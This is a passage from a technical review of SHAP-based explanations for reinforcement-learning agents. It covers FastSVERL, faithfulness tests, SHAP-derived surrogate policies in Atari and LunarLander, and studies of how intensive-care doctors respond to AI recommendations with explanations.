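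One solution is to train the agent with missing inputs. *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026) removed random sensors while training a controller for the plasma in a fusion device. The sensors' importance ranking hardly changed with the share of sensors removed (the rank correlations were above 0.96). Stable rankings aren't necessarily correct, though, and these came from gradients of an additional network output rather than of the control action. Training with missing sensors also produces a different agent, so it can't explain an existing one.

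A fairer test of an existing agent would use the rule from SVERL's action game, in which an agent that cannot observe a variable acts as it does on average across states that match everything else it observes. The network would then receive only familiar states. But for continuous variables, the analyst would have to estimate these averages, as FastSVERL, described below, does.

Whatever replaces the missing input, the agent has to act on it for more than one step. Editing a recorded state and reading off one action would miss the later states that the change leads to and any recovery by the agent. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which studies robots that follow instructions using camera images, captures both. It groups inputs by type and by phase of the task, then reruns the robot's policy with some of these groups altered.

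### Jumps in SHAP values over time

Engelhardt and colleagues warned about jumps in SHAP values for the Swimmer, and their warning applies even to very simple policies. Suppose a policy applies a force of +1 when a velocity is positive and −1 when it is negative, and both signs are equally common. Only the velocity matters, so its SHAP value is +1 or −1. This value flips whenever the velocity changes sign, even though the rule and the velocity's importance stay the same.

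Plotting absolute values removes the flips in this example but doesn't solve the general problem. Whenever an action passes through its average, its SHAP values must add up to zero, and they may all shrink together even if no variable has lost influence. To test whether a variable's influence changed between two moments, one can vary it across its range at both moments and compare how much the action changes.

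### Learning the Shapley values with FastSVERL

Computing exact Shapley values under the conditional treatment requires an average over all the states for each of the $2^n$ coalitions, and Rachum and colleagues put the practical limit at about 20 variables. In the largest Mastermind game that Beechey and Şimşek used, a single explanation would involve about 2 × 10²² terms. Their method, FastSVERL, replaces the calculation with two neural networks.

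The first network, described earlier, estimates payoffs from states in which a placeholder hides the variables outside a random coalition $C$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\beta) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(\pi(s,a) - \hat v_\beta(s,a,C)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $\hat v_\beta$ is the network's output, the states come from rollouts of the agent, and every action is equally likely. The loss can't reach zero, because the network can only learn the average action probability across states that give it the same input.

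The second network outputs the Shapley values of all the variables at once. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\Bigl(\hat v_\beta(s,a,C) - \hat v_\beta(s,a,\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in C}\hat\phi_i(s,a;\theta)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

and draws coalitions in proportion to the KernelSHAP weights. This is essentially KernelSHAP's regression, but KernelSHAP solves it again for every state, whereas the network learns a solution for all states together. Once training is over, an explanation takes a single run of the second network plus a small correction, which makes the values add up correctly:

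$$\phi_i \approx \hat\phi_i + \frac{1}{n}\Bigl(\pi(s,a) - \hat v_\beta(s,a,\emptyset) - \sum_j \hat\phi_j\Bigr)$$

In the battery example, the SHAP values of price and charge must add up to 0.75 when the agent sells. If the network outputs 0.30 and 0.35, the correction adds 0.05 to each. The corrected values, 0.35 and 0.40, add up correctly, but the true values are 0.375 each.

The same method works for predicted return, with the value estimate in place of the action probability. The return game needs an extra network, because hiding variables in one state changes what the agent earns later. This network, $V$, estimates the return from any state $s$ when the agent lacks the variables outside $C$ in the explained state $s_e$:

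$$\mathcal{L}(\beta) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(r + \gamma V'(s' \mid s_e, C) - V(s \mid s_e, C)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next state and $V'$ an older copy of the network. Beechey and Şimşek prove that the first two losses lead to exact values if the networks are flexible enough and training finds the best solution. They have no such proof for $V$, which they train like a Deep Q-Network. A variant that reuses the agent's old experience learned faster than one that collects new experience.

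### How accurate the learned values are

In the small Mastermind game, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the action game's payoffs and for the return game's payoffs and Shapley values. Errors in the first network carried over into the later ones. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical difference of 0.1, which would matter for a change in probability. The errors were also low for action and predicted return in a game with 15 variables and over 100,000 states, where exact values of the return game could not feasibly be computed.

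Beechey and Şimşek counted training updates and did not record computing time. In a grid with an adjustable number of dimensions, the number of updates needed to reach a fixed loss rose with the number of states but barely with the number of variables. In each of the three largest Mastermind games, which had 24 to 36 variables, the two networks for the action game together needed roughly two million updates, even though the number of states grew more than 6,000-fold across those games.

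A simpler version omits the first network. Its training target is the action probability in one random state that shares the known values, rather than an estimated payoff. These targets are noisy but correct on average. In the small game, this version halved the training time and was as accurate as training with exact payoffs. It requires recorded states that match the known values exactly, so it wouldn't work directly with continuous sensor readings.

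For the largest games, Beechey and Şimşek could only judge the explanations by whether they made sense. In their example, the agent has made four guesses at a four-letter code and is about to play CCCB. The second, third and fourth guesses have the largest attributions, and the first has almost none. They consider this logical because one can deduce from the later guesses alone that the code consists of one B and three Cs, which makes the first guess redundant.

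The first guess, AACA, is needed to work out the code. The later guesses leave two possibilities, CCBC and CCCB, and the clue for AACA rules out CCBC by showing that the C is in the right place. The small attribution to the first guess may still be correct, since the agent chose its later guesses after seeing that clue, and they could carry the same information. But the stated reason for trusting the explanation, that the first guess is redundant, is wrong, much as in the Taxi task.

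Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSURE*, ran a stricter test. They explained predicted returns in tic-tac-toe and a small version of Minesweeper, where they could compute exact Shapley values from each agent's own outputs. One of their methods trains a separate network on states with hidden variables, as FastSVERL does for payoffs. The rank correlation between this method's Shapley values and the exact ones was 0.63 in tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, 0.49 against a strong one and 0.66 in Minesweeper. Since they included every coalition, the errors came from the estimated payoffs, not from sampling coalitions.

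Their own agent learns from the start to form a belief about hidden squares, and reached 0.67, 0.67 and 0.80. An agent trained on hidden squares without this belief did not consistently improve on the separate network. The comparison slightly disadvantages the separate network, which learned from games with 10 per cent random moves but had to explain positions from perfect play. Still, the results show that a learned explanation can rank many variables in the wrong order. Farhadyar and colleagues add that larger tasks need tests that don't depend on exact values.

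### Old data and changing policies

When collecting new rollouts is impractical, FastSVERL can learn from the agent's training buffer. The weights described earlier, which compare how likely the final and older policies were to take the recorded action, lowered the error in the small Mastermind game. In a small grid, the raw weights made the estimates worse than using no weights. Dividing the weights in each training batch by their sum gave the best results with old data. Limiting extreme weights, a common way to stabilise training, made the estimates less accurate.

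The weights are meant to correct how often each state occurs, but on average they don't, so it is unclear why they help. Suppose the final policy always turns left in a certain state, and an early policy turned left on 25 of 100 visits. Each left turn gets a weight of 1/0.25, or 4, and every other visit gets a weight of 0, so the total is still 100. The state counts as much as before, even if the final policy almost never reaches it. A proper correction would also have to account for the earlier actions that led to the state.

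The explanation networks can also learn alongside the agent, which would let engineers follow an explanation during training. Beechey and Şimşek tried this for predicted return, with 1, 2, 10 or 50 updates of the explanation networks for each update of the agent. The error started low because an untrained agent's predictions barely depend on its inputs. With 1 or 2 updates, the error jumped when the agent suddenly improved, but with 10 or 50 it stayed fairly low. So an explanation is least reliable when the agent's behaviour changes most, unless the analyst uses much more computation for the explanation than for the agent.

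### Measures of faithfulness

An attribution is faithful if it reflects how the agent works, and researchers measure this in several ways. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the common test for agents is to remove the inputs or states that an explanation marks as critical and measure how much performance drops. Removing the others should make little difference. Sarpong and Commey also list a measure of whether the attributions add up to the change in output. SHAP passes this automatically because it satisfies the efficiency axiom. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that different measures can rank two explanations in opposite orders.

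The scores in *XRL-Bench* depend heavily on how the tests are set up. Besides the test described earlier, which sets a method's top-ranked variables to zero, the benchmark has one that zeroes the bottom-ranked variables. Zeroing the top variables should change more of the agent's actions, but for the game Flappy Bird this was true only of TabularSHAP. The other six methods showed the reverse, which is worse than one would expect from a random ranking. But the agent does nothing about ten times as often as it flaps, so if zeroed inputs make it do nothing, most of its actions stay the same whichever variables are zeroed. The benchmark also ranks variables both by signed and by absolute values and reports whichever gives the better score.

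*XRL-Bench* also measures stability, based on how much an explanation changes when the state changes slightly. Stability is a poor substitute for faithfulness because an explanation that never changes is perfectly stable, and explanations of a policy that switches abruptly between two actions should change abruptly too.

A more direct test is to use an explanation to predict what the agent will do, then run the agent. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* with three agents in Crafter, a survival game in which players collect materials and make tools. One agent seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. A language model reads an explanation, proposes five edits to the state and predicts the agent's action after each. A program then makes the edits, runs the policy and counts the correct predictions.

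| Source of the explanation | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Language model without explanation tools | 14% |
| Dashboard with the output of SHAP and other tools | 20% |
| Language model with the tools, following a fixed procedure | 17% |
| The same, with a second look at its own draft | 18% |
| The same, with each claim tested by running the policy | 46% |

Giving a language model SHAP values and other tools hardly improved its explanations. They became much better when the model treated each claim as a hypothesis, edited the state to test it and dropped the claims that failed. The results don't separate the effect of SHAP from that of the other tools, and because the tests depend on what each explanation claims, a simple explanation may face easier tests. But the results are consistent with the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, since the tests measure how the agent acts in nearby states,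 which SHAP values often can't show.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) also found that SHAP did better on the size of effects than on their direction, this time in language models. For 116 internal features, the rank correlation between SHAP importance and the measured size of the effect of changing the feature was 0.26 for one type of model and 0.28 for another. The correlation for direction wasn't distinguishable from zero. In the first type, two other attribution methods gave the same results as SHAP, so their agreement wasn't evidence that any of them was right.

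One of the more convincing checks on an agent comes from the commercial game Naraka: Bladepoint. *XRL-Bench* describes computer-controlled fighters that attacked twice before a special move, although expert players attack once. SHAP values for the second attack pointed to an input that marked the special move as unavailable. The engineers traced this to a programming error that made the game treat a fighter as off the ground after an attack. After they fixed it, the fighters learned the expert sequence. The engineers might have found the error without SHAP, but the repair tested the explanation, which a plausible plot alone could not do.

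## Simplified policies and tests with human readers

If SHAP values capture how an agent makes decisions, they should help someone build a simpler policy that behaves the same way, and help people predict the agent's actions or notice its faults. In three papers published between January 2025 and November 2026, researchers try to build simpler policies, and in the two later papers they also have people read the policies.

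### From Shapley values to a readable rule

A surrogate policy is a simple model, such as a short formula or a decision tree, that imitates a trained agent. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, argue that Shapley values explain single decisions but don't let anyone reproduce or predict the agent's behaviour as a whole. Their method, later named SILVER, uses the Shapley values to build a surrogate:

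1. Record the trained agent and calculate the Shapley value of every variable in each sampled state, using the conditional treatment.
2. Sort the states into as many clusters as there are actions, so that states with similar Shapley values end up together.
3. Find boundary states, whose Shapley values are about equally far from the centres of two clusters. The agent is supposed to be undecided there.
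4. Look up the original variables of the boundary states and fit a linear formula to them.

For a Deep Q-Network (DQN) agent in CartPole, the result was

$$f = -0.5x - 0.687\dot{x} - 1.09\theta - \dot{\theta} - 0.018$$

where $x$ and $\dot{x}$ are the position and velocity of the cart, and $\theta$ and $\dot{\theta}$ are the angle and angular velocity of the pole. The surrogate pushes the cart left if $f$ is positive and right otherwise, so it moves the cart towards the side on which the pole is falling. Li and colleagues also made surrogates for agents trained with PPO and with Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), which trains a policy and a value function together. All three earned the maximum return of 500 over ten test episodes.

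Their other task was MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The surrogates for PPO and A2C reportedly did better than the original agents. But these policies are readable enough to check, and the formulas as printed don't get the car up the hill. The formula for PPO is $0.35x - \dot{x} - 0.3$. In the standard version of the task, $x$ never exceeds 0.6 and $\dot{x}$ never falls below −0.07, so the formula is always negative and the car always accelerates to the right. The formula for A2C has the same problem. Perhaps the researchers rescaled the variables without mentioning it.

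The argument for using Shapley values to find the boundary is also weaker than it looks. By the efficiency axiom, the Shapley values in a state add up to the action minus the average action. With two actions, only two sums are possible, which Li and colleagues use to prove that a flat boundary separates the two groups of states. The same proof would work for any attributions with the correct sum, even if the whole sum were assigned to an irrelevant variable.

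They also prove that every state is equally far from this boundary, so distance from it can't show where the agent was nearly undecided. In the battery example, clustering correctly puts the sale in one group and the three "hold" states in the other, but all four states tie as the best boundary state. In larger tasks the method picks out particular states because it measures distance from the cluster centres, but the proof doesn't show that the agent was undecided in them.

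### What SHAP contributes in the later versions

In October 2025, Qian and Zhao extended the method to two Atari games, Ms. Pac-Man with nine actions and Road Runner with 18. They recorded 1,000 episodes per agent and calculated SHAP values for the 16 compressed screen variables described earlier. With so many actions, a state can lie near several clusters, so the agent's action can't be determined from the clusters. They therefore ran the agent's policy on each boundary state and labeled the state with the resulting action.

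Each pair of actions has one boundary state, which gives 36 for Ms. Pac-Man and 153 for Road Runner. Qian and Zhao fitted a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression to these few states. These surrogates can't choose an action that is missing from the labels. The logistic regression for the PPO agent in Ms. Pac-Man, for instance, covers only four of the nine actions.

In *ReShap*, Qian and colleagues fit the same three kinds of model to every recorded state and the agent's action in it, instead of selecting boundary states as before. They still calculate SHAP values, but only to describe the agent and accompany the surrogate, so the tree would be exactly the same without them.

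| Version | Use of SHAP values in the fit | Source of the actions | States used |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | choose the states | clusters of Shapley values | boundary states |
| October 2025 | choose the states | the agent | 36 or 153 boundary states |
| *ReShap*, November 2026 | none | the agent | all recorded states |

A high return for a *ReShap* surrogate is therefore not evidence for or against its SHAP values. The researchers could have tested the SHAP values in the earlier versions by comparing the boundary states with the same number of randomly chosen states. If the random states had worked as well, the SHAP values would have added nothing.

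The closest thing to this comparison is a CartPole experiment in *ReShap*, where linear surrogates made with and without SHAP-based selection performed similarly. It isn't a clean test, because the formulas printed for the older method are identical to those of Li and colleagues, so the two sets of surrogates may imitate different agents.

### How well the surrogates perform

Fidelity is the share of states in which a surrogate chooses the same action as the agent. In the October version, fidelity was often a poor guide to return. The logistic regression for PPO in Ms. Pac-Man had a fidelity of 82.9 per cent but a low return, whereas the tree for DQN in Road Runner had a fidelity of only 54.7 per cent and slightly outperformed the agent. The trees for PPO in Ms. Pac-Man and A2C in Road Runner also slightly outperformed their agents.

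*ReShap* adds LunarLander and gives these returns, as percentages of the original agent's return:

| Task | Agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Road Runner | DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| Road Runner | PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| LunarLander | DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |
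| LunarLander | PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander | A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |

The linear regressions do badly because, as described earlier, they predict the action's number. In LunarLander, small errors build up over an episode until the lander crashes. Percentages also exaggerate differences when the original agent is weak. If an agent earns 40 points in a task where a good one earns over 200, a surrogate with 198 per cent of its return still earns only about 80.

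For the DQN agent in LunarLander, the tree had a fidelity of 78.0 per cent and the logistic regression 73.0 per cent, but the logistic regression earned over four times as much reward. One wrong action close to the ground can do more harm than many higher up. A surrogate's mistakes also take it to states the agent never visited, and fidelity on the agent's own states doesn't measure how well the surrogate acts there.

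Qian and colleagues treat return as the main measure and fidelity as secondary, which makes sense if the surrogate will replace the agent. But fidelity matters more for explaining the agent, and a surrogate that gets twice the agent's return is clearly not a faithful copy.

The trees are also less readable than they seem. *ReShap* prints them with at most three levels of questions to keep them legible, but the returns and fidelity scores come from the full trees. The paper therefore doesn't show that a tree small enough to read can play the games well. In the Atari games, the surrogate still needs the agent's network to turn the screen into 16 numbers.

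### The agents that always took the same action

The A2C agents in *ReShap* are missing from the Atari rows because each repeated a single action throughout. One is the Ms. Pac-Man agent mentioned earlier, and the other took the same action in all 278,159 recorded Road Runner states. Their SHAP values were negligible because every coalition's payoff is an average of recorded actions. If an agent always takes action 8, this average is 8 whichever variables are known, so every Shapley value is zero.

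The network may still use the screen despite these zeros. The agent presumably took the most probable action at every step of its rollouts. Suppose action 8 has a probability of 0.9 when a ghost is near and 0.5 otherwise. The agent takes action 8 either way, so SHAP values for the chosen action are zero, but SHAP values for the probability of action 8 would show the ghost's effect. Small differences of this kind could explain why the bars in the SHAP chart are tiny rather than exactly zero.

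A surrogate for an agent that always takes the same action is trivial. A tree with a single leaf, "always take action 8", has 100 per cent fidelity. Logistic regression can't be fitted, because it needs at least two different actions. The A2C agents in the October version took several actions, so A2C doesn't always produce agents that repeat one action.

### What a good surrogate proves

A high-fidelity surrogate shows that a simple rule can reproduce the agent's choices in the recorded states, but not that the agent's network uses the same variables as the rule. In the battery example, the rules "sell if the price is high" and "sell if the battery is full" each imitate networks A and B perfectly and earn the same return, although each network uses only one of the two variables.

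Agreement between a surrogate and SHAP is somewhat more informative, though both describe the same recordings. In LunarLander, vertical velocity has the largest SHAP values for all three agents, and the tree for PPO also splits on it first. But in the linear regression for DQN, vertical velocity has the smallest coefficient of the eight variables, about −0.03.

The numbering of the actions probably explains this. In the logistic regression for the same agent, a faster descent makes the main engine (action 2) more likely and the other three actions less likely. Moving from action 0 or 1 to action 2 raises the action number, and moving from action 3 to action 2 lowers it, so the effects can cancel out. A reader of the linear formula would conclude that the speed of descent hardly affects this agent's choice of action.

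### Can people follow the simplified policy?

Both later papers include a human study. Qian and Zhao recruited 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, and *ReShap* reports on 50 participants. Participants saw states from Ms. Pac-Man together with a decision tree fitted to the PPO agent, and had to work out which action the tree would output. The researchers recorded their answers and response times. After four questions, participants rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

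In one question, variable 12 is 6,892.5, variable 4 is 765.0 and variable 2 is 6,187.5. The October tree checks whether variable 12 is at most 14,173.3, then whether variable 4 is at most 2,304.7, then whether variable 2 is at most 6,694.6. All three conditions are true, which leads to action 7. Someone who has never heard of Ms. Pac-Man could get this right, because the question only tests whether people can follow a tree. It doesn't test whether they can predict the agent, which sometimes acts differently from the tree, and it doesn't involve SHAP values.

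The questions printed in *ReShap* also don't fit the tree they are supposedly based on. That tree begins with variables 13, 7 and 11, but the questions give values only for variables 2, 4 and 12. The questions fit the October tree, so the study probably tested that older surrogate, fitted to 36 states, rather than one of *ReShap*'s own.

Qian and colleagues present the answers, times and trust ratings in charts and give no averages in the text. They conclude that their method preserves human comprehension and trust, and the October abstract says it substantially improves human understanding. Neither study had a comparison group that predicted actions without the tree, so neither can show an improvement.

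The trust ratings don't measure calibration, although the researchers call this part of the study "trust calibration". Trust is well calibrated if people trust good policies more than bad ones, so participants would have to rate several policies of clearly different quality. The researchers instead describe showing them paired clips of the PPO agent and its surrogate tree, which earned similar returns.

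Explaining the tree in words doesn't solve the problem of unnamed variables. Qian and colleagues asked a language model to describe individual decisions and give a reason specific to the game, but its description of one move in Ms. Pac-Man only lists which numbered variables were above or below their thresholds.

### Do attributions change what doctors do?

The best evidence on how people respond to explanations of a reinforcement-learning agent comes from intensive care. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) tested the AI Clinician, an agent trained on 17,083 patients' records to recommend doses of fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for sepsis. The explanations used simple feature importance, a broad category of attribution that includes more than SHAP.

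Each of the 86 doctors prescribed both treatments in 16 cases. In some cases they had no advice, and in others they saw colleagues' prescriptions, the agent's recommendation, or the recommendation with an explanation. The researchers compared prescriptions for the same patients with and without each kind of help.

| Help | Average change in fluid dose (ml per hour) | Average change in vasopressor dose (micrograms per kg per minute) |
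|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| Recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| Recommendation and explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The recommendation influenced the doctors, but adding the explanation made no clear difference. Doctors also took about the same time with and without it. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the recommendation alone may have persuaded everyone who could be persuaded, or that the explanation may have been too basic. Some doctors commented that the variables highlighted in the explanation made no physiological sense.

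That last comment raises a difficulty for any attribution method, because an explanation can accurately show that an agent relies on an odd variable, and doctors would then be right to find it unconvincing. The experiment measured how far doctors changed their doses. It didn't measure whether the new doses were better, since nobody knows the correct dose for these patients. A useful explanation might make doctors follow good advice more and bad advice less, which could leave the average change the same.

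On a scale from 1 to 5, junior and intermediate doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at 2.22 on average and senior doctors at 1.97. Doctors who gave higher ratings didn't follow recommendations that came with explanations more closely.

In a later experiment, reported in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues had 19 intensive-care doctors treat a mannequin in a simulated ward while wearing glasses that tracked their gaze. The doctors chose doses, saw a safe or unsafe recommendation from a fictional AI system, and could then change the doses. The screen also showed four explanations modelled on real ones for reinforcement-learning systems: similar training examples, differences in Q-values, predicted mortality and feature importance.

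Doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) compared with 704 for safe advice. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation received about 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference the study couldn't distinguish from chance. The study had too few doctors to rule out a real effect, and it showed all four explanations together, so it can't isolate the effect of feature importance.

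Doctors' ratings again did not match their behaviour. They rated the training examples as clearly less useful than the explanations in general, but looked at them more than at any other explanation once the researchers adjusted for size on the screen. By the same measure, they looked least at feature importance. Looking at an explanation doesn't mean understanding it, and doctors may have looked at the training examples so much because they found them confusing.

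### Testing SHAP with human readers

It is very hard to find controlled studies of whether SHAP values help people predict an agent's next action, choose the better of two agents, or find a fault. Engineers used SHAP to trace a bug in Naraka: Bladepoint, but no second team looked for the same bug without SHAP. The closest substitute is the Crafter experiment, in which a language model, not a person, read the explanations and predicted few actions correctly.

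SHAP researchers could copy the designs of experiments on other kinds of explanation. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) divided people into four groups. One saw only the game and the agent's actions, and the others also saw saliency maps (which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output), bars showing the rewards the agent expected, or both. At each decision point, participants predicted the agent's action. Replacing the saliency maps with SHAP plots would show whether the plots improve predictions.

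*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) tested fault-finding by randomly assigning 37 people to see explanations and 33 to see none, then asking them to identify what had caused an agent to fail. It measured accuracy, satisfaction, trust and mental effort separately. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also asked people to predict whether an agent would go up or down, and separately surveyed them on how clear, useful and trustworthy the explanations seemed.

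A study of SHAP would also need a group that sees plausible but false SHAP values, e.g., values from a different agent. Nagendran and colleagues cite a non-medical experiment in which people followed advice more when it came with an explanation, whether the explanation was good or poor. If false SHAP values raised trust as much as real ones, the trust ratings would not measure the quality of the explanation. If only the real values improved predictions, that would be good evidence that people can learn something about the agent from them.
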